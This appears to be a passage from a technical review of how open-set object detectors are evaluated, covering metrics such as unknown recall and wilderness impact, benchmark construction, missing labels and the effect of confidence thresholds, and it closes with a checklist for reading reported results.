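The easiest way to reduce open-set errors is to return fewer boxes. Sarkar and colleagues tested several ways to train the part of their detector that proposes regions. The version with the fewest open-set errors made 6,758 but had an mAP of only 15.9 on known classes, while their final version made 13,695 and had an mAP of 61.6. The version with the fewest errors also had the worst wilderness impact of the five they compared, so the problem was visible in that metric.

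#### Different thresholds behind the same names

Hosoya and colleagues found from published code that researchers usually count open-set errors among all boxes with a score of at least 0.05, but measure wilderness impact at the threshold where the detector finds 80% of known objects. The two figures in a results table therefore usually come from different thresholds, and neither can be calculated from the other.

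Ammar and colleagues point out that a fixed score threshold can affect detectors differently. A threshold of 0.05 may exclude most of one detector's boxes and almost none of another's.

Published error counts for the same detectors vary widely. *Knowing the Unknown* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 4,498 open-set errors for RandBox, which learns from randomly placed regions, and 10,459 for ORE. Ammar and colleagues measured 44,224 for RandBox and 8,279 for ORE. Both tests used the VOC classes as known and the other COCO classes as unknown, but with different test images. RandBox made less than half as many errors as ORE in the first test and more than five times as many in the second, so a count copied from another paper is a poor basis for ranking detectors.

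### Finding the unknown objects

Two metrics count the unknown objects that the system correctly flags:

unknown recall = correct flags / labelled unknown objects = 30/200 = 15%

unknown precision = correct flags / all flags = 30/50 = 60%

*Unknown Sniffer for Object Detection* (2023) also combines precision and recall on unknown objects into an unknown F1, which is 24% here. Some papers also average over IoU thresholds stricter than the usual 0.5, which lowers their recall.

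Montoya and colleagues divide missed objects into those the detector mislabelled and those it ignored. In the example, the system flags 15% of unknown objects, mislabels 12.5% and ignores 72.5%. The survey *Open World Object Detection* (2024) lists another pair of metrics that separates finding an object from naming it. Unknown detection recall is the share of unknown objects that get a box with any label, here 55/200 = 27.5%. Unknown detection precision is the share of these boxed objects that the system flags as unknown, 30/55 = 54.5%. The product of the two is the unknown recall, 15%.

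Unknown average precision also depends on how the system ranks its flags. The calculation is the same as for a known class:

AP = Σₙ (rₙ₊₁ − rₙ) p(rₙ₊₁)

Here r is recall, and p(r) is the highest precision at that recall or any higher one. If all 30 correct flags rank above the 20 false ones, precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.15, and AP is 0.15. If all the false flags rank first, the highest precision is 0.60, and AP is 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09. AP can't exceed the detector's final recall, so a detector that misses most unknown objects can't have a high AP.

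High recall doesn't guarantee high AP. On road photographs, Ammar and colleagues' own detector, OW-DETR++, had an unknown recall of 74.5% but an unknown AP of 3.1. OpenDet's unknown recall was slightly lower, at 71.5%, but its unknown AP was three times as high, at 9.3.

#### Credit for finding an object under the wrong name

If elephants are an unknown class, a detector that boxes every elephant but labels them all as cows has an unknown AP of zero, the same as one that misses them all. Ammar and colleagues therefore add two metrics. One measures how well the detector finds objects, regardless of class. The other accepts either "unknown" or a known class from the same broad category, such as "airplane" for a helicopter.

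On images with only unknown objects, OpenDet had an unknown AP of 45.4, compared with 9.0 for OW-DETR++, but OW-DETR++ led by 56.4 to 32.5 when class names were ignored. Ammar and colleagues attribute OpenDet's drop to frequent double detections, where one object gets both a known and an unknown label. The metric that ignores class names may be more relevant for a car that only has to stop, but a wildlife survey that collects unfamiliar species needs the unknown label.

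#### Unlabelled objects and false flags

Measuring precision and average precision (AP) on unknown objects requires labels for every unknown object, because a correct flag on an unlabelled object counts as a false positive. For this reason, *Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning* (2022) reports recall on unknown objects instead of AP.

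Missing labels can greatly lower the measured precision for unknown objects. In *Beyond Known Objects*, Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026) relabelled a commonly used test set and raised the number of labelled unknown objects from 433 to 1,853, while the number of images stayed almost the same. With the old labels, a perfect detector that flagged all 1,853 would have had an unknown precision of about 23%. The effect on recall is less predictable because it depends on whether the detector finds the unlabelled objects more or less often than the labelled ones.

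### The cap of 100 boxes per image

Unknown recall does not penalize false flags, so a detector can raise it by covering the image with boxes. Lv and colleagues say this can make the metric lose its practical meaning. They keep at most 100 boxes per image after non-maximum suppression, and they reran a leading competitor under the same limit. Zhang and colleagues likewise score only the 100 boxes per image most likely to contain an object.

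Earlier papers also limited how many detections counted toward recall. Inkawhich and colleagues used 100 per image, and *Unsupervised Recognition of Unknown Objects for Open-World Object Detection* (2023) used a fixed number of the highest-scoring flags.

Capping the number of boxes per image makes comparisons fairer, but a cap of 100 is high. If the 200 unknown objects in the example were spread over 100 images, a detector could flag 10,000 boxes and find 160 of the objects, giving 80% recall but only 1.6% precision. Zhang and colleagues' relabelled test set has 890 images and 6,796 labelled objects, known and unknown, so the cap allows about 13 boxes per object. Reporting recall at 10 boxes per image as well as 100 would show whether a detector ranks real objects first.

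Even with a cap, recall and open-set errors can change independently. Lv and colleagues built their detector in steps, and the table shows four of them. The new proposal stage is less biased toward known classes. The background test flags regions that don't resemble background, and the attribute check lowers an object's score for a known class if the object lacks attributes of that class.

| Version | Unknown recall (%) | Wilderness impact | Open-set errors | mAP, known classes |
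|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base detector | 21.8 | 0.0566 | 6,765 | 61.1 |
| With new proposal stage | 25.9 | 0.0536 | 8,029 | 61.7 |
| After adding the background test | 50.4 | 0.0460 | 6,264 | 62.6 |
| After adding the attribute check | 50.1 | 0.0369 | 3,648 | 62.4 |

The new proposal stage raised unknown recall but also added more than 1,200 open-set errors, even though wilderness impact improved slightly. The attribute check removed 42% of the errors while recall stayed almost the same, so recall alone would not have shown the benefit of the check.

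### When ignoring an elephant counts as success

Inkawhich and colleagues criticise earlier definitions of success for leaving out the recall of unknown objects. Miller and colleagues, and later Dhamija and colleagues, wanted detectors to avoid labelling unknown objects as known classes. Du and colleagues wanted detectors to flag unknown objects, but only those that already had a bounding box. A detector could meet either definition perfectly and still miss unknown objects entirely.

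In the example, a detector that produced no detections for the 200 unknown objects would have an absolute open-set error, normalised open-set error and wilderness impact of zero. Only a measure such as unknown recall, which would also be zero, would show that it had missed them all.

The earlier definitions still suit software that only has to count cows. The criticism applies when researchers use these metrics as evidence that a system will notice unfamiliar obstacles. Hosoya and colleagues similarly accept wilderness impact and open-set error as measures of how unknown objects disturb known-class detection, though only at a single threshold. They consider these metrics insufficient for detectors that are meant to find unknown objects.

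### How the confidence threshold changes the results

The next table shows how the example might change with the confidence threshold. The middle row is the original example, where the detector correctly detects 80 of the 100 known objects. The "False" column counts false detections on images without unknown objects.

| Threshold | Correct | False | Open-set errors | Correct flags | False flags | Wilderness impact | Unknown recall | Unknown precision | Ignored |
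|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.09 | 4.5% | 90% | 92.5% |
| Medium | 80 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 20 | 0.25 | 15% | 60% | 72.5% |
| Low | 90 | 110 | 50 | 60 | 240 | 0.25 | 30% | 20% | 45% |

The high threshold gives the best wilderness impact and unknown precision and the fewest open-set errors, while the low threshold gives the best unknown recall. Lowering the threshold from medium to low doubles the open-set errors, but wilderness impact stays at 0.25 because the number of other detections also doubles.

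The confidence threshold can also change how detectors rank, as Hosoya and colleagues found when they plotted open-set errors and wilderness impact over the full range of thresholds. FPR95 and AUROC depend on the threshold too, because it determines which boxes reach the uncertainty test.

Zhang and colleagues choose the threshold that maximises the sum of known-class mAP and unknown recall, each divided by its highest value over all thresholds. This gives equal weight to the same relative loss in either metric, which may not suit a particular application. The method also requires labelled unknown objects.

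Inkawhich and colleagues instead average over rejection thresholds. Their average open-set precision sets 21 targets for unknown recall, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. For each target, they find the rejection threshold that reaches it and measure mAP on the known classes:

AOSP = (1/21) Σ (known-class mAP at unknown recall r), summed over the 21 targets

Targets that the detector can't reach count as zero. If known-class mAP is 60 at the first four targets and 40 at the next two, and the detector can't reach the other 15, AOSP is (4 × 60 + 2 × 40)/21 = 15.2. AOSP favors detectors that find unknown objects without losing known ones. But false flags on background don't lower it directly, so extra boxes can improve it, up to a limit of 100 boxes per image.

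### Figures for a safety decision

A developer deciding whether to deploy a system should fix both the confidence threshold and the rejection threshold before the final test. The report should then include these figures at those settings:

- precision and recall on known objects, with and without unknown objects in the test;
- the shares of unknown objects that the system flags, mislabels and ignores, given separately for near and far unknowns;
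- the number of false flags per image, including those on known objects;
- the number of unknown objects and classes in the test, and how thoroughly people labelled them.

AUROC and FPR95 can help a developer choose an uncertainty score, but they can't replace these figures.

The number of unknown objects matters because a small test can miss rare errors. If a system mislabels none of 200 independent unknown objects, its true error rate could be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Many photographs of the same few classes are weaker evidence than the same number of independent objects.

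False flags per image are more useful than unknown precision for predicting performance in use, because precision falls when unknown objects are rare. If the example's 20 false flags came from 400 images, unknown precision would drop from 60% to about 3% on a road where an unknown object appears once in 100 images.

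## Test sets with unknown objects

The builder of a test set must choose which objects count as unknown, find photographs of them, and make sure the detector hasn't already learned about them. These choices vary between test sets and heavily affect a detector's score.

### Three ways to build a test

Dhamija and colleagues proposed the first formal protocol for testing detectors on unknown objects. Since then, the most common approach has been to train a detector on the 20 VOC classes and test it on COCO, where the other 60 labelled classes serve as unknowns. This needs no new labels, but it also changes the source of the photographs. In tests by Ammar and colleagues, OpenDet's mAP on known classes fell from 82.7 on VOC images to 63.4 on VOC and COCO images together. Unknown objects probably caused some of that drop, but COCO's pictures of known classes, such as cows and chairs, may also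 be harder than VOC's.

The second approach holds out classes from a single dataset. Miller and colleagues devised this recipe to test GMM-Det:

1. Divide the labelled classes into known and held-out classes.
2. Remove every training and validation image that contains a held-out object, even if it also contains known ones.
3. Train the detector on the remaining images.
4. Test it on the full test set, where every detection on a held-out object is an open-set error.
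5. Test it again without the images that contain held-out objects, to measure ordinary performance.

One open-set split of VOC keeps the first 15 classes as known and holds out the last 5, which include sheep. The corresponding COCO split keeps 50 classes as known and holds out 30.

Removing whole images can leave too few examples of a known class. If "person" is held out and "handbag" is known, most pictures of handbags are removed, because someone is usually carrying the handbag. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend that the share of examples kept for each known class be at least the share of classes that remain known, which is 75% for the VOC split and 62.5% for the COCO split. They note that this isn't always possible when many classes are related.

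The third approach, from open-world detection, releases the classes in stages. After each stage, the detector has to recognise all the classes released so far and flag the rest as unknown. Hosoya and colleagues list the usual division of COCO:

| Stage | Classes added | Known | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 20 VOC classes | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 5 outdoor objects, 5 accessories, 5 appliances, 4 animals, truck | 40 | 40 |
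| 3 | 10 kinds of sports equipment, 10 foods | 60 | 20 |
| 4 | 5 electronic, 7 indoor and 6 kitchen objects, 2 pieces of furniture | 80 | 0 |

The elephant is one of the four animals in the second stage, so it is unknown only in the first. By the third stage, the unknown objects are all household items such as laptops and cups. A change in unknown recall between stages therefore reflects different objects as well as changes in the detector. Unknown recall can't be measured in the fourth stage, because no labelled unknown classes remain.

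### Unlabelled objects in the training images

Ammar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of test. In an "unseen" test, the training images contain no unknown objects. In an "unlabelled" test, the training images may contain unknown objects, but these have no bounding boxes. Training on VOC and testing on COCO gives an unlabelled test.

Unlabelled objects in the training images can affect test results in two opposite ways. An ordinary detector is trained to treat these objects as background, so it may ignore them in the test, which lowers its count of open-set errors without showing that it can handle new objects. A detector that looks for possible objects in the background, such as ORE, may instead learn to label them as unknown. Its unknown recall then partly measures how well it recognises objects it was trained on.

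Results from Ammar and colleagues suggest that the second effect is large. Their detector, OW-DETR++, uses DINOv2 features to find likely objects in the unlabelled parts of training images and learns to flag them, which OpenDet doesn't do. On the unlabelled VOC and COCO test, OW-DETR++ had an unknown recall of 36.0%, compared with 14.5% for OpenDet. On an unseen test of road scenes, its lead was only 3 percentage points. The two tests also differ in their scenes and classes, so the training images may not explain the whole change.

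The recipe for holding out classes avoids this problem only if the labels are complete, because an image with an unlabelled sheep stays in the training set. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that relabelling raised the number of labelled objects by up to 40% on COCO and up to 60% on KITTI, a collection of driving scenes. Most of the added objects were small, partly hidden or tightly packed. The training images therefore probably still contain some held-out objects, though mostly inconspicuous ones.

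Miller and colleagues had too few photographs of a person holding objects up to a robot to train on, so they couldn't apply their recipe to them. Instead, they used detectors trained on all of COCO and treated wallets, pencil cases, hair clips and sprayers as unknown. COCO doesn't label these objects, but its photographs may well show some of them, so this part of the evaluation is closer to a test on objects that were unlabelled in training.

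### Known objects among the supposed unknowns

Du and colleagues introduced a benchmark together with their training method VOS, and later work on uncertainty scores for detectors adopted it. Every detection on the benchmark's COCO and OpenImages photographs of unknown objects counts as an error, because these photographs are assumed to contain no known classes.

Montoya and colleagues inspected the photographs and found this assumption was false. For a detector trained on VOC, 106 of the supposedly unknown images showed people or parts of people, and 142 showed dining tables, both of which are VOC classes. Many of the tables had been missed because the labels covered only the food, plates and cutlery on them. Four more images contained other known classes.

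*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (2026) found that up to 13% of the objects in widely used test sets of unknown objects belonged to known classes. The effect on the scores can be larger than 13%, because detectors are more likely to box known objects than unknown ones. Suppose a test set contains 130 known objects and 870 unknown ones, and the detector boxes 100 of the known and 200 of the unknown. A perfect uncertainty score would accept the 100 and reject the 200, but the benchmark treats all 300 as detections that should be rejected. At the threshold that keeps 95% of known objects, the perfect score would accept about 95 of the 300, giving an FPR95 of 32%. Its AUROC would be about 0.83 instead of 1. A worse score that also rejected some known objects, such as people in unusual poses, could rank higher.

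Image classification has the same problem. *In or Out?* (2023) describes a manual check of 400 random images from each of several collections used as unknowns for ImageNet classifiers. In two of them, more than half of the images showed a known ImageNet class. For example, one included photographs of hayfields, although "hay" is an ImageNet class.

The VOS benchmark also leaves out images in which the detector finds nothing. In the worst case, this excludes 59% of the images. Training with VOS reduced that figure only to 54%.

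### Near, far and farther unknowns in FindMeIfYouCan

Montoya and colleagues built the FindMeIfYouCan benchmark in 2025 by cleaning and extending the VOS benchmark. They used the labels to remove images with known classes, then checked the remaining images by eye. For the VOC detector, they divided the images into near and far unknowns and added more images from COCO and OpenImages. They call the unknowns for the BDD100K detector "farther" because those images were less similar to the training images, as measured with the image network CLIP. The six resulting sets contain 7,767 images in total.

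The tests covered Faster R-CNN, with and without VOS training, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, each with several single-pass scores, none of which used dropout sampling. The rejection threshold was set to keep 95% of known detections.

The systems correctly flagged about 14% of near unknowns on average across detectors and scores. For farther unknowns, scores based on features alone flagged about 9%, while scores based on the detector's outputs, or on outputs and features together, flagged about 3%.

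The table shows results for ordinary Faster R-CNN with the energy score. The "Ignored" column is 100% minus the percentages of flagged and mislabelled objects.

| Unknown objects | Flagged (%) | Mislabelled (%) | Ignored (%) | Unknown precision (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, near | 24.8 | 16.0 | 59.2 | 75.9 | 0.865 |
| COCO, far | 9.9 | 9.8 | 80.3 | 66.3 | 0.823 |
| COCO, farther | 3.0 | 2.0 | 95.0 | 22.9 | 0.724 |
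| OpenImages, near | 15.2 | 18.1 | 66.7 | 73.6 | 0.815 |
| OpenImages, far | 6.6 | 5.8 | 87.6 | 70.1 | 0.818 |
| OpenImages, farther | 3.4 | 0.6 | 96.0 | 22.1 | 0.733 |

The detector missed most unknown objects in every set. On the farther sets, it drew boxes around only about 5% of them, so even a perfect uncertainty score could have flagged no more than that. Dropout sampling could do better only if its repeated passes produced boxes on objects that a single pass missed. AUROC barely reflects these misses. On OpenImages, AUROC was nearly the same for near and far unknowns, although the detector flagged more than twice as many of the near ones.

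The averages also include scores that fail on a particular detector. With Mahalanobis distance, Faster R-CNN flagged 0.2% of COCO's near unknowns, while the best score for that detector, a form of entropy, flagged 26.1%. A developer who chooses the score carefully can therefore expect to flag more than 14% on similar images.

#### Easier to find and more often mislabelled

A detector returns a box only if some known class scores high enough. A zebra looks like a horse, so it gets a box, probably labeled "horse". The uncertainty test then either correctly flags the zebra as unknown or misses it, which counts as an open-set error. A fire hydrant resembles none of the VOC classes, so the detector usually returns no box, and the system can neither flag the hydrant nor make an open-set error on it.

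In the table, near unknowns are mislabelled more often mainly because more of them have boxes. Of the COCO objects with a box, the energy score flagged 61% of the near ones and 50% of the far ones. On OpenImages, it flagged 46% of the near ones and 53% of the far ones. The difference may be small because the confidence threshold selects far objects that look like a known class, which would make them about as hard to reject as near ones.

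In image classification, near unknowns are generally harder than far ones. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes the usual tests for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, in which the near unknowns are similar photographs of other classes and the far unknowns are pictures such as house numbers, textures and handwritten digits. The classifier scores every image, so it can't overlook a far unknown, which is usually easy to reject. But a detector has to find the object first, and it tends to miss strange ones.

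#### Limits of the comparison

The results for farther unknowns come from a different detector, which was trained on driving classes and tested on general photographs, so the setting changed along with the objects. The drop from near to far unknowns is better evidence about the effect of similarity, because the same VOC detector produced both results.

Dividing unknowns into near and far is also partly a matter of judgement. The list of near unknowns pairs zebras with horses and laptops with televisions, but it also pairs carrots and spoons with dining tables, which they appear with but don't resemble. Elephants aren't on the list, so they would count as far, even though Dhamija and colleagues' Faster R-CNN confidently labelled one as a cow.

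RT-DETR had an unusual advantage because Montoya and colleagues started from a version that had already been trained on all 80 COCO classes, including those later used as unknowns. With feature-based scores, it flagged 15% to 25% of farther unknowns, while neither Faster R-CNN nor YOLOv8 flagged more than 6.3%. The 9% average for these scores therefore comes largely from RT-DETR. The earlier training may explain part of its lead, although RT-DETR drew boxes around fewer of COCO's near unknowns than Faster R-CNN did.

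### Missing labels and COCO-Open

Montoya and colleagues acknowledge that missing labels can distort their figures.

Zhang and colleagues released COCO-Open in May 2026 to reduce this problem. They started with COCO-Mixed, a set in which the 80 COCO classes are known and other objects are unknown. They added labels for missed objects such as traffic cones, and a second person checked the labels. They also removed ambiguous images, including one of a bowl of soup in which each piece of vegetable could count as an object, and one of what could have been a cat or a fur coat. The number of labelled unknown objects more than quadrupled, while the number of known ones rose only from 4,751 to 4,943.

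The next table compares the same detectors on the old and new sets. NAN-SPOT is Zhang and colleagues' own method. It adds a small module to a trained detector to estimate whether each box contains any object.

| Detector | Unknown recall, COCO-Mixed (%) | Unknown recall, COCO-Open (%) | Open-set errors, COCO-Mixed | Open-set errors, COCO-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OW-DETR | 17.8 | 13.5 | 1,296 | 3,755 |
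| CAT | 15.9 | 9.6 | 1,343 | 4,131 |
| PROB | 46.9 | 37.6 | 770 | 1,855 |
| HYP-OW | 48.7 | 37.5 | 326 | 881 |
| NAN-SPOT | 48.1 | 39.2 | 104 | 308 |

Unknown recall fell for all five detectors, so the newly labelled objects were harder to find than the old ones. Open-set errors roughly tripled, but the number of labelled unknown objects grew even more. For PROB, the errors per labelled object fell from 1.8 to 1.0. The detectors apparently ignored many of the new objects, neither flagging nor mislabelling them. With the old labels, measured unknown recall had therefore been too high, and more than half of the open-set errors had not been counted.

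The ranking changed only slightly. HYP-OW had the highest recall on the old set but fell just behind NAN-SPOT and PROB on the new one. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* also found that better labels changed scores considerably but left rankings largely stable. So incomplete labels may be good enough for choosing between two detectors with very different scores, but not for estimating how many unknown objects either will miss.

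NAN-SPOT's lead calls for some caution because its extra module was trained on about 400 images with labelled unknown objects. The detectors tested on COCO-Open were also trained on COCO photographs, which probably include, without labels, traffic cones and other objects that the test treats as unknown.

Zhang and colleagues also used LVIS, which labels many more classes than COCO but not every example of each class. The highest unknown recall on LVIS was 18.1%. They attribute the low figure to missing labels, but recall counts only labelled objects, so missing labels alone don't clearly explain it. Many of the labelled objects may be hard to find.

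### What counts as an unknown object

Adding more labels to a test set doesn't settle which things should be labelled. Hosoya and colleagues argue that the task "detect every unknown object" has no definite answer. An image classifier judges the whole image, so "unknown" can mean anything outside the known classes. A detector also has to decide which parts of the image to report. It learns this from labelled examples, and there are none for classes that nobody has specified.

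They therefore separate three tasks. The first is to detect known objects without mistaking unknown ones for them. The second is to detect every unknown object as well, which they consider ill-defined. The third, which they propose, is the narrower task used in the OCSI-Net tests, where unknown objects belong to the same broad category as the known classes. Evaluators can then judge whether each flag is right and calculate average precision for unknown objects.

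Hosoya and colleagues built four tests of this kind. For animals and vehicles, they randomly divided the OpenImages classes into four groups and used each group in turn as the known classes. For birds, they used three of four groups of species as known. For traffic signs, they grouped signs that tend to appear in the same photographs, to imitate a system that moves from one region to another. They removed images with unknown objects from the bird and sign training sets. From the animal and vehicle training sets, they removed only the unknown objects' labels, so those objects still appear in the images.

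OpenDet's average precision varied widely with the choice of known classes. Across the four groups, it ranged from 25.8 to 37.9 on unknown animals and from 10.2 to 19.0 on unknown vehicles. A difference of a few points between two papers therefore means little if they used different class splits.

The tests also included a simple baseline that compares a box's two highest class scores. With Faster R-CNN on animals, it flags the box if the highest score is less than 15 times the second highest. In the running example, the elephant scores 0.936 for cow and 0.047 for horse, a ratio of about 20, so the baseline would accept it as a cow. The baseline still beat OpenDet on unknown animals in three of the four groups, but OpenDet did better on birds and traffic signs. Hosoya and colleagues concluded that no method they tested was good enough for practical use.

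#### Several categories at once

Ammar and colleagues extended the narrower task to several broad categories. Their benchmark, OpenImagesRoad, has 228,153 road images with 1.1 million labelled objects. Within each category, the more common classes are known (50 in total) and the rest are unknown (113 in total). They removed labels for parts of objects, such as clothing, and count any detection outside the chosen categories as false.

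Ammar and colleagues also kept every image with a labelled unknown object out of the training set, so that the unknown objects are unseen before testing. They say the thorough OpenImages labels guarantee this. Montoya and colleagues found unlabelled people in the COCO and OpenImages photographs of the VOS benchmark, so the guarantee may not fully hold, although Ammar and colleagues used a corrected version of the labels.

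The benchmark's results are clear, but they may not show how well a detector would work in a car. To select road scenes, Ammar and colleagues excluded every image with an indoor object, including furniture, so the benchmark can't test whether a detector would notice a sofa that had fallen off a lorry. Chan and colleagues' obstacle test for segmentation avoids this problem by defining unknown objects partly by location, as things lying on the road. That definition suits driving better, but it wouldn't work for a wildlife survey.

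Hosoya and colleagues' objection is convincing against any claim that a detector finds unknown objects in general. Even COCO-Open, which is meant to have every object labeled, excludes the images where people couldn't decide. The objection is much weaker against a test that specifies which objects the system must find and why they matter for its intended use.

### A checklist for reading a reported result

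- **Meaning of "unknown":** Were the objects absent from the training images, or only unlabelled? Did a pretrained part of the system learn from them earlier?
- **Source of the images:** Do the known and unknown objects come from the same collection? If not, a score may respond to the style of the photographs.
- **Known objects in the unknown set:** Did anyone check the images by eye, including for objects without labels?
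- **Ignored objects:** How many unknown objects had no box, and at what confidence threshold?
- **Similarity:** Are there separate results for near and far unknowns, and how did the researchers divide them?
- **Completeness of labels:** Could correct flags count as errors because the objects had no label?
- **Use of unknown examples:** Did the method use labelled unknown objects for training or for choosing its thresholds?
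- **Choice of classes:** Did all methods use the same known classes, and did the researchers try more than one split?
- **Required objects:** Does the test cover the things that the system must notice in use, such as a sofa on the road?
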